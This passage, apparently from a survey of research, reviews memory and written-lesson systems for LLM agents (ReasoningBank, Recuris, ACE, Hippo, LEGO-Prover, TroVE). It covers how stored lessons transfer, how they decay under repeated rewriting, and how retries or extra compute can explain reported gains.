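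ReasoningBank stores strategies that the model writes after each task. The model judges its own attempt and writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model is instructed not to mention particular websites or requests. For a new task, the agent receives the items from the most similar past task. The system never merges or deletes items, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that the store grows quickly and adds many tokens to the prompt.

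ReasoningBank raised success on the same WebArena tasks from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Flash's success rate on 187 shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of six tasks.

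These gains are fairly consistent across models, but they come mostly from closely related tasks. On WebArena, the past task most similar to a new one may well come from the same template. Tasks that span several websites are a harder test, but WebArena has only 29 of them. ReasoningBank solved one more of these than the baseline with Flash, two more with Pro and one more with Claude. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues described earlier, which used other models and domains, ReasoningBank gained only 13 tasks out of 600.

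Having a model read stored advice before acting should help that advice transfer to new tasks. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in Voyager, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, the model still decides each step after the program has retrieved a skill or an insight. Wang and colleagues lost this flexibility when they turned their web workflows into functions that run from start to finish. A flight-booking function types in a city and carries on, but the website may first ask which of several nearby airports the traveller wants. An agent that treats the same workflow as advice can notice the question and answer it.

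### Lessons from other kinds of programming task

In most of these experiments, the new tasks were close to the ones that had produced the lessons. Kim and colleagues put more distance between them in their study of April 2026. They used six coding benchmarks:

- LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming problems
- Aider Polyglot, with exercises in several programming languages
- SWE-bench Verified
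- Terminal-Bench 2, which has tasks that an agent carries out at a command line
- ReplicationBench, where the agent reproduces results from astrophysics papers
- MLGym-Bench, with machine-learning research tasks

An agent running on GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. The same model judged each attempt and wrote the workflows, summaries and insights described earlier, while the trajectories contained the original commands and their results. On each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three runs (pass@3). Working back from the scores gives a total of 491 tasks.

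| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot | 100 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| ReplicationBench | 90 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
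| MLGym-Bench | 12 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| All tasks | 491 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

Every format did better than no memory, and the more general formats did best, which is consistent with the argument for transfer. Insights also raised the overall score of DeepSeek V3.2 from 54.2% to 56.8% and that of Qwen3-Coder from 48.3% to 50.1%. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5 mini averaged 63.0% with insights from other benchmarks and 60.1% with ReasoningBank, which learned from the benchmark being tested. However, ReasoningBank had only 97 memories to draw on, compared with 431 from the other benchmarks, and the agent generally did better with more memories.

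The formats differ in more than generality, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with other insights. They had a model guess the original task from each insight, then classed the 30% that revealed the most about their source as task-specific and the 30% that revealed the least as task-agnostic. Across three benchmarks, the agent averaged 52.3% with task-specific insights and 53.4% with task-agnostic ones. The task-agnostic insights did better on all three, but the difference is only about three tasks in 290. The agent averaged 51.5% without memory and 54.3% with the full set of insights.

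Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for general memories. They represent a memory m and a new task x as vectors, e(m) and e(x), and split the memory into a part that holds across domains and a part specific to its source:

$$e(m) = z_{\text{inv}}(m) + z_{\text{sp}}(m)$$

The usefulness of the memory for the new task is then

$$U(x, m) \propto \langle e(x), z_{\text{inv}}(m) \rangle - \langle e(x), z_{\text{sp}}(m) \rangle$$

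where the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. If memories have a fixed size, more general content leaves less room for specifics, and expected usefulness rises. But this result follows from the assumption that specifics act only as noise on a new task. The formula even counts a match between the task and the memory's details as a cost. That can't be right for nearby tasks. An agent that has to heat an egg in a new kitchen benefits from the detail that the last agent used a microwave.

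### What the agent took from the lessons

Kim and colleagues collected the tasks that the agent solved only when given the insights and had GPT-5 classify how the insights helped. Just 5.5% of the benefits came from suitable algorithms or data structures. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, testing each small change, keeping to the required output format and allowing for missing software packages. These habits are useful in almost any programming task, which would explain why they transfer.

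The 5.5% is only a rough estimate, because GPT-5 assigned a benefit to every rescued task, including any that the agent solved by luck. In one example, an insight from a LiveCodeBench problem recommended checking a fix with quick, self-contained tests. The agent cited this insight while repairing a bug in the web framework Django, and succeeded where the agent without memory had failed. But the two agents had also planned to edit different files, which the advice about testing doesn't explain, so it's hard to be sure that the insight caused the success.

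If most of the benefit comes from good habits, a fixed paragraph of programming advice might work just as well as lessons from experience. The study did not test this. Universal advice should work equally well whichever model wrote it, but one result suggests that the source of the lessons matters. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5 mini averaged 51.8% with lessons written by DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own. These differences are small, though, and come from single runs.

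The lessons sometimes did harm as well, and Kim and colleagues describe three kinds of negative transfer:

- **Domain-mismatched anchoring:** a memory resembles the new task on the surface, and the agent takes over assumptions that don't hold.
- **False validation confidence:** a memory about testing leads the agent to trust its own superficial checks and overlook the task's formal requirements.
- **Misapplied best practice:** the agent follows a routine that worked before, even though the new task calls for something else.

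In one failure, the agent applied a workflow for writing R files to a C++ project and overwrote the existing files without checking how they were organized. General advice also caused problems. One insight was to check that all the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. When the agent had to train models to navigate a maze, it used this insight to justify a short trial run in place of the full training. General advice contains fewer wrong details to copy, but the agent can still misinterpret it.

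### How strong the coding result is

With insights, the agent solved 275 of the 491 tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), compared with 257 without memory and 262 with trajectories. The gain is smaller for someone who runs the agent once. The average single-run score rose from 43.5% without memory to 45.4% with insights and 43.8% with trajectories. The four formats ranked in the same order on both measures.

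The agent's largest gain in percentage points, 8.3 on MLGym-Bench, came from completing one more task (9 of 12 instead of 8). ReplicationBench supplied 7 of the 18 additional tasks. Trajectories did slightly better than insights on LiveCodeBench and Aider Polyglot and equally well on SWE-bench Verified, so the overall lead of insights comes entirely from the other three benchmarks.

The scores don't show how many tasks changed outcome. By the formula for paired runs, the standard error of the 3.7-point gain is about 1.4 points if one in ten did and 2.0 points if one in five did. Since all three models improved, the gain over no memory is probably real. The 2.6-point lead of insights over trajectories is less certain, because it is smaller and comes from only one model.

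### Sixteen failed tasks and eighty-six new ones

The rule about exchanges comes from Recuris, a system that produced much larger gains on more closely related tasks. It was tested on the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders in a database according to the shop's policies. The agent ran on Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which the researchers describe as mid-sized. A reflector studied the agent's failures on 16 tasks and revised its memory. Besides written skills, the memory contained a record of what the customer had asked for and what remained to be done, rules for when to show the agent a skill, and checks that an action had really taken place.

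The August 2026 study tested an agent on 86 unseen tasks, with four attempts at each. With the initial memory, which contained no skills, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of attempts. The study also tested nine revised memories from three runs of the learning procedure. Eight of them raised success by 9.0 to 17.4 points, and the interval for each of these eight gains excludes zero. The 17.4-point gain is the best of nine results, so luck probably contributed to it, and further updates to that memory cut the gain to 9.3 points. The study reports settled gains of 9.3, 10.5 and 11.9 points for the three runs.

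The researchers also built a second version of the reflector from scratch, using different software. The two versions made similar repairs. Both added a record of whether the customer had authorized a request, a check before the agent acts, and skills that discourage unnecessary escalation of cases. This suggests that the lessons depended more on the failures than on the model that wrote them.

The memory also helped some models that were not used to produce it. On all 114 retail tasks, it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%, so the gains are not limited to weak models. However, the 114 tasks include the 28 the researchers used to write and screen the memory, so this is not a fully held-out test.

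Recuris did not help in every test. In the airline part of τ²-bench, two memories showed no clear effect on 25 and 29 unseen tasks. The agent already succeeded in 73% and 81% of attempts, and the memory could repair few of the remaining failures. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain either. Gemini 3.7 Flash started at 73.5% on the retail tasks, close to Claude Opus 5, but gained only 4.8 points, with an interval that just includes zero. In a separate test of four smaller models on 86 to 88 retail tasks, the lessons clearly helped only GPT-OSS-20B, which gained 10.2 points. The other three gained between 0 and 2 points.

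Terminal-Bench 2.1 was harder still, because its tasks share neither tools nor policies. In 13 runs of the learning procedure, no revision passed the screening. The researchers then let the system write lessons between attempts at the same task. It solved 53 of 87 tasks within four attempts, compared with 51 when it retried with its original memory.

On the retail tasks, only one revised memory brought no clear gain. It contained skills that the agent never saw on any of the 86 tasks, because the rules for retrieving them were faulty.

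A further experiment tested the written skills and the record of unfinished requests separately and together. On the 114 retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 58.1% of attempts with neither, 60.1% with the skills alone, 82.0% with the record alone and 83.6% with both. Showing it every skill on every turn gave only 65.6%. The agent's most damaging habit was agreeing on a change with the customer and then never making it. In 42% of the conversations that required a database change, the agent without memory made none. The record prevents this by keeping a request open until the database confirms the change.

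The reflector could revise the record in response to failures, so the record is not just a fixed part of the software. The same system with its initial memory brought no measurable gain on four other models. Experience from the 16 tasks therefore carried over to new ones, but mostly as a checklist that the program maintains and only slightly as advice for the agent to read.

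## The case that written lessons make agents worse

Further updates to Recuris's best retail memory nearly halved the gain from using it. Critics of written lessons expect such losses because an agent that keeps learning has to keep revising its notes, and each revision summarizes an earlier summary. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 2% chance of surviving 400.

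Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson holds, because the sentence reads just as well without them. The model bases each revision on its previous notes and no longer has the original trajectories to check them against, so it builds on any mistakes they contain. On this view, an agent that learns for long enough would do better with no stored lessons.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tracked one insight through 200 updates. They ran ExpeL, the system that edits and votes on a list of insights, on ALFWorld, with the small model GPT-5 nano making the updates. The top insight began as advice for tasks in which the agent has to examine one object with another: find both, try using the second object directly, and move things only if that fails. By update 80, it had become advice to take simple actions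 with few prerequisites. By update 200, it was advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent already does. Meanwhile, the insight's score rose from 28 to 99, because the entry kept the votes for earlier versions when the model replaced its content.

### How memories decline as updates accumulate

The study, from May 2026, compares two ways of turning trajectories into lessons. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the trajectories and writes the memory once. In streamed consolidation, it reads them in small batches and revises the memory after each batch, as an agent that learns while it works would have to. On ALFWorld, agents with streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents with one-pass memories. Both kinds of memory came from the same successful trajectories, so the difference must come from how the model updated the memory.

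When GPT-5.4 mini revised its memory after every four trajectories on ScienceWorld, its test score peaked at around 20 updates and then declined until update 100, sometimes to below its score without memory. On WebShop, the same model scored 0.64 with workflows drawn from 8 examples but 0.20 with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. The trajectories themselves remained useful as their number grew.

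Repeated revision can make a good memory worse. Qwen3.5-27B solved 19 of 48 ALFWorld test tasks without memory and 41 with ten insights that GPT-5.4 had written from 768 successful trajectories. After GPT-5 nano revised this memory 200 times, the agent solved only 22. An early version included the advice that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it in the fridge or sink. The final version lacked this advice, and 21 of its 38 entries began with an instruction to light the target objects with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. However, GPT-5 nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so the experiment shows only the effect of revision by a weaker model.

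Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested stronger models on ARC-AGI Stream, their own set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them. The model has to write a program that makes the change. Four models could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. The table shows how many of 50 test puzzles they solved.

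| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models scored highest well before the end. But the best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck inflates it, and a later score would probably be lower even if the memory hadn't changed. Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended up solving five fewer puzzles than without memory, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more, although according to the study's summary all four ended at or below their starting level. With only 50 puzzles, none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

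The same caution applies to the study's test of seven published memory systems, which measures each system's fall from its peak, a number that can't be negative. The largest falls were 50 points with GPT-5.4 mini and 20 with Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop, no system fell by more than 7.6 points with Sonnet 5. Long prompts do not explain the declines, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.2.

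### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

The study's best-known result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them ten times with the correct solutions in view, revising its memory after each puzzle. It then solved 10 of the 19, compared with 18 when it used a memory written in one pass.

The abstract says GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of these puzzles, but the introduction says 46%, and the results section says its accuracy fell to 54%. Ten out of 19 is 52.6%, so 54% is roughly the success rate, and the model failed on a little under half.

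Even so, the fall from 100% exaggerates the damage. A model's answers vary between runs, so if researchers select the puzzles it has just solved, it will probably do worse on them next time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles. It solves about 70 in the first run and about 49 of those 70 in a second. Its score on them falls from 100% to about 70%, even though it has no memory of the first run.

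Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. The streamed memory averaged 55.8%, close to the original result, but the one-pass memory averaged 70.0%, far below the original 95% (18 out of 19). The gap between the two methods shrank from 42 points to 14. The repeats don't include a no-memory score for these 19 puzzles, so they can't show how much of the fall the memory caused.

A larger test gives better evidence on that question. It used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least five of ten runs without memory.

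| Memory | Average success rate | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass of streamed updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall is now 20 points instead of 47. Selection may still inflate the 58.5% slightly, because the no-memory runs determined which puzzles qualified. But selection can't explain the further fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth passes, since the agent had a memory in both.

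The last column shows that after one pass, the agent failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs, even though its average had barely changed. At even odds, ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand tries, so luck can't account for 11 such puzzles. To keep its average at 55%, the agent must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The first version of the memory therefore seems to have made the agent more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. By the tenth pass, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to about 64%.

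Written lessons hurt performance partly because the model relies on them too heavily. GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, raised accuracy with a ten-pass memory from 47.9% to 66.3% by adding an instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative hints.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The study identifies three kinds of failure. The first is wrong grouping, in which the model draws one lesson from episodes that don't belong together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one memory contained only an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. One test puzzle only required erasing every object of a certain colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that was right on all ten test grids. With the entry in its prompt, it looked for a frame, returned an empty grid and failed all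 ten.

The model can tell the puzzle types apart. When it could keep examples without writing lessons from them, its collection covered all six types, but only after 71 updates and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different types. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that memories declined faster when each batch mixed several types of task than when it contained only one.

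In the second kind of failure, the lesson becomes too general. GPT-5 mini rewrote a lesson from one puzzle 50 times. The puzzle required recolouring the largest object, and the first version of the lesson gave maximum size as an example of what to look for. The instruction in the last version was to find the "maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying size.

A general lesson can do harm if it doesn't specify when to stop. One of eight workflows in a WebShop memory was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable". When the researchers deleted this workflow and kept the other seven, GPT-5.4 mini made a perfect purchase for 14 of 50 requests instead of 7, and GPT-5 mini for 23 instead of 18. Both models turned pages less than half as often. These are single runs, but we would expect this change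 in behaviour if the workflow had been causing the failures.

Overgeneral entries also build up as an agent moves between tasks. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent whose memory drew on all the tasks so far ended 203 points behind one whose memory drew only on the current task. A model judging the entries classed them as overgeneral about five times as often in the first agent's memory. One such entry recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, which is bad advice when the task is to freeze it.

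The third failure is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the model repeatedly revised its memory on puzzles of one type, it could still solve the same puzzles but failed on new instances that were simple variations. An ALFWorld memory in the study contained a similar instruction to put a mug straight into the cabinet once it is hot. Some ALFWorld tasks do require a mug in a cabinet, but others require a heated object on a countertop or shelf.

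These failures have opposite causes. Very similar episodes don't show the model which details are accidental, but the model is more likely to combine lessons that should stay separate when the episodes in a batch are very different.

### Which part of the update does the damage

To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what the model could do during an update. GPT-5.4 studied 400 puzzles with their correct solutions, one at a time, and had to write something after each. It then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same six types. Without memory, its accuracy was 38.6%.

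| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons while seeing the old ones, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons lowers the score by 6.8 points, the difference between the first two rows. Allowing deletion as well adds 14 points, which suggests that removing bad lessons helps even though editing them does not. Hiding the old lessons, so that the model can't base a new lesson on an earlier mistake, adds 20 points to the 50.0%. The agent loses the last 6.6 points when the model first turns a solved puzzle into a lesson.

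In this table, showing the model its old lessons does more harm than rewriting, although the study calls rewriting the most damaging single step. The effect of rewriting is also uncertain. The first row is an average of ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while the next three appear to be single runs on 50 puzzles, each with a standard error of about 7 points.

Writing the first lesson may also lose little apart from program code, which the solved puzzles in the last row included. When the stored solutions were in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons written without access to the old ones.

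How often the model updates its memory also matters. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and the memory grew too large for the prompt. With 32 puzzles per update, the version that allowed rewriting reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 43.2% with one puzzle per update. Letting the model decide when to write lessons made no consistent difference. It raised accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0% with one puzzle per update but lowered it from 47.8% to 39.8% with eight.

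Even constant rewriting left the agent slightly above its no-memory score of 38.6%. This is consistent with the fall on the 33 puzzles, because GPT-5.4 could often solve those without memory, while the 50 new puzzles included many that it would have failed without it. The experiment supports the claim that rewriting loses much of what the agent has learned, but not that it leaves the agent worse off than having no memory.

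### Editing separate items

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already described how rewriting can destroy an agent's memory. Its example was Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which the model keeps a document of strategies and code snippets and rewrites all of it after each task. On AppWorld, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens by the 60th update, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update shortened the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar collapse on ALFWorld, where Qwen3.5-27B went from solving 37 of 48 tasks to 24 after a single update merged 50 entries into one.

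Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) updates an agent's memory in small pieces instead of rewriting all of it. The memory is a list of short items, each with an identifier and a count of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. After each task, a reflector draws lessons from the trajectory and a curator turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software, not a language model, adds these to the list, and a separate step removes items that are close in meaning to others. Most of the list therefore stays the same from one update to the next.

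The researchers also argue that language models work better with long, detailed notes than with short, general lessons, because a model can pick out the relevant parts when it needs them.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, ACE raised the average of four success measures from 42.4% to 59.5%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran ACE with the whole memory rewritten instead of updated item by item. On AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, the agent completed 76.2% with itemized updates, 67.3% with rewriting and 63.7% with no memory. Rewriting removed most of the gain, but the agent still did slightly better than with no memory.

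Another of their experiments suggests that errors don't have to accumulate. They had a reflector deliberately write harmful advice while DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to label items in financial reports. When the reflector did this at every fifth update, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without sabotage and 70.7% with no lessons at all. Accuracy fell below the no-lessons level, to 66.7%, only when every update was sabotaged. The other updates had correct answers to learn from, so an agent without correct answers might be less robust.

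ACE did less well when Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared its lessons with logs of the attempts they came from. They gave one agent the logs and other agents lessons that ACE, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) or Dynamic Cheatsheet had drawn from the same attempts. A model had shortened each log but not combined the logs into general lessons. The ALFWorld results for the two GPT models are averages of four runs on 48 tasks, and the AppWorld results cover 100 tasks.

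| Benchmark and model | No memory | All logs | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.6% | 91.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 50.5% | 81.9% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 19% | 8% |
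| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

Lessons did better than no memory in 10 of the 21 comparisons, worse in 7 and equally well in 4. They beat the logs only twice, both times with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld. The ALFWorld tasks come from familiar rooms and belong to the same six types as the stored attempts. This favours the logs, because an agent can often copy what worked before.

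ACE raised ALFWorld scores by 24 and 10 points with the two GPT models, but on AppWorld it improved only one of four models. This is much weaker than its original AppWorld results, perhaps because its lessons now came from attempts by GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-27B instead of the agent's own. When ACE could also use correct answers, Qwen3.5-27B reached 76%, the best result for that model.

On WebShop, workflows improved all three models tested, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 20 for GPT-5 mini and 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored so close to zero with GPT-5 mini that the researchers stopped testing them. The same model scored 39 out of 100 without memory, so a fault in the setup seems as likely an explanation as harmful advice. But ACE also fell 50 points from its peak on AppWorld with GPT-5.4 mini, as mentioned earlier. Storing lessons as separate items reduces the damage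 from rewriting but doesn't reliably prevent a decline.

### A decline without rewriting

Rewriting can't be the only cause, because agents have also become worse with a system that only adds lessons. In *Hippo* (October 2026), Song, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol learn from a long sequence of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. At intervals, they tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. ReasoningBank, which never edits or merges its entries, helped at first but eventually lowered the agent's scores on both sets below what it scored without memory. Agent Workflow Memory had the same effect. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Agent Workflow Memory held 270.

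Song and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. New entries may crowd useful old ones out of the search results, and a model that judges its own attempts too kindly may save bad advice that the agent keeps rereading. They did not test these explanations separately.

Their own system, also called Hippo, takes more care over what it stores:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times with the same memory.
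2. A judge looks for failures and for successes that rest on faulty reasoning, and the model writes a reflection on each.
3. The model compares the eight attempts and writes one lesson that states when it applies. If all eight attempts were sound, it writes nothing.
4. It checks the new lesson against similar ones in the store. It can add and delete lessons but not edit them, and it resolves conflicts by making the conditions explicit.
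5. Before a new task, the program finds the most similar lessons, and the model chooses one that applies or none at all.

After 400 tasks, the agent solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, with only 83 lessons in its memory. The better of the two older systems reached 62% and 60%. When Hippo could add lessons but not delete them, it reached 72% and 66%. Each set has only 50 tasks, and all the systems learned from the tasks in the same order, so a different order might change the size of these gaps.

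Tests on WebArena's website tasks separate the effects of the different steps. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.2%.

| How the system wrote and updated lessons | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Summarized each attempt separately, only added lessons | 61.3% |
| Compared attempts, only added lessons | 70.1% |
| Compared attempts, repeatedly rewrote lessons | 54.6% |
| Compared attempts, added and deleted lessons | 72.9% |

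This is stronger evidence against rewriting than most of the results from May. The model is much more capable, the benchmark has over 700 tasks, and rewriting lowered success by almost 10 points compared with no memory. But the harm is avoidable. In the same comparison, lessons from the same kind of evidence raised success by almost 9 points when the system compared attempts and did not reword stored lessons.

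The WebArena results have a weakness, however, because Hippo's judge had access to the correct answers. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a customer had spent on food, and all eight attempts failed. The judge's feedback was that the total should include a share of the shipping costs, and this went into the lesson. On a later question about home decoration, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with the lesson and in none without it. The agent had learned how the benchmark counts spending, which it could hardly have discovered from its own failed attempts.

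Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 88.5%, even though the judge had no access to the correct answers. Three weaker models gained between 7.4 and 8.1 points. The scores are averages over all eight attempts, so the extra attempts do not raise them directly, although a user would have to pay for those attempts. The agent worked through the tasks in order of their identifiers, which begin with the name of the software project, so many of its lessons only had to apply to the next bug in the same project.

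## The case that the gains come from something other than the lesson

An agent that learns from written lessons usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may attempt each task several times, see test results that the baseline never sees, call the model more often and read a longer prompt, any of which can change its score. On this view, researchers often credit the lessons with gains that come from these extras, and a baseline with the same extras would do about as well. Losses can also come from the extras, since a long prompt may distract a model even if the advice in it is sound.

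Extra attempts alone can raise success rates about as much as a good memory. On WebArena's website tasks, Song and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 64.3% of tasks on an average attempt, but 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. With lessons from Hippo, which also makes eight attempts per task, it solved 72.9% on an average attempt. The last two figures measure different things, because a user who runs the agent eight times still has to know which attempt succeeded. But Hippo's judge had the correct answers and could have identified that attempt, so the agent could have handed in a correct solution to about as many tasks without storing any lessons. Lessons are more useful when the agent gets only one attempt. Song and colleagues conclude that such a method must beat plain retries, with the same feedback and the same definition of success, before anyone credits it with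 an improvement.

### Counting how often agents reuse what they store

A stored lesson that caused a gain should show up in the agent's later work. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for evidence of this in two systems that solve mathematics problems, both with reported gains in accuracy.

The first, LEGO-Prover, turns written proofs into formal ones that the proof checker Isabelle can verify. Its prover attempts the theorem with the help of stored lemmas, small proved statements that larger proofs can use. Its evolver proves lemmas that the prover has requested and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas while making up to 100 attempts per problem.

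Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the logs of the prover's 495 successful final attempts. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, had appeared in its prompts during those attempts. Just one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Since the prover might have reworded a lemma, they also searched for the names alone. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

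The second system, TroVE, answers competition problems from the MATH dataset by writing Python programs. It ran on CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. For each question, the model writes five programs without the library, five that create a new function, and five that use a stored function. The system then takes the most common answer. After 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions. Only two of them appeared again in correct solutions. A test for perfect squares appeared once, and a test for prime numbers appeared twice. The count excludes import statements such as `import math`, which a model would probably write anyway.

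To find out what produced the gains, the researchers gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own store, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another, and kept the rest of the system the same. On 12 problems, with GPT-4o-mini and 50 attempts each, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. It could still store a lemma it had failed to prove and try again, so the researchers suggested that self-correction was the main source of the gains. However, a shared library has little chance to be useful with only 12 problems.

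Researchers testing TroVE dropped the five programs that used stored functions and had the model write more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested, significantly on two. In number theory, for example, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They therefore attributed TroVE's gain to self-consistency, which means taking a majority vote over many answers.

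TroVE's developers reported 20% accuracy on MATH for their system and 12% for a baseline without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave the baseline the same number of model calls as TroVE. With 15 programs per question, the baseline reached 24%, while the rerun of TroVE reached 22%. Correcting an error in TroVE's voting procedure raised its score to 25%, but its 1-point lead over the baseline is not significant.

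This study attributes the gains to extra computation rather than self-consistency. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the baseline also chose its answer by majority vote, and generating 15 programs helps little without a way to choose among them. If a perfect judge had picked the answer, TroVE would have solved 44% and the baseline 43%. Perfect selection would therefore have added 19 points to either system, while the library added about one.

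### Using a lemma once

A library might still help if the model imitates stored lemmas without copying them, as LEGO-Prover's developers argued. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si tested this with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025). They measured the share of each lemma's words that would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear, in order, within a proof. A lemma that the prover had adapted would need few changes.

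Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not shown to the prover served as a comparison. The lemmas in the prompt matched at least one proof more closely than the unseen ones did, so the prover was using them. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word. But the lemmas in the prompt were no more likely than the unseen ones to match two different proofs. They seem to have served as intermediate steps for a single problem, which makes them closer to notes for a retry than to transferable lessons.

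LEGO-Prover also used more computation than its baseline, which asks the model to translate the written proof. Judging by cost, one attempt took about 6 times as much with the two GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model and number of problems | Plain prompting | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
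|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

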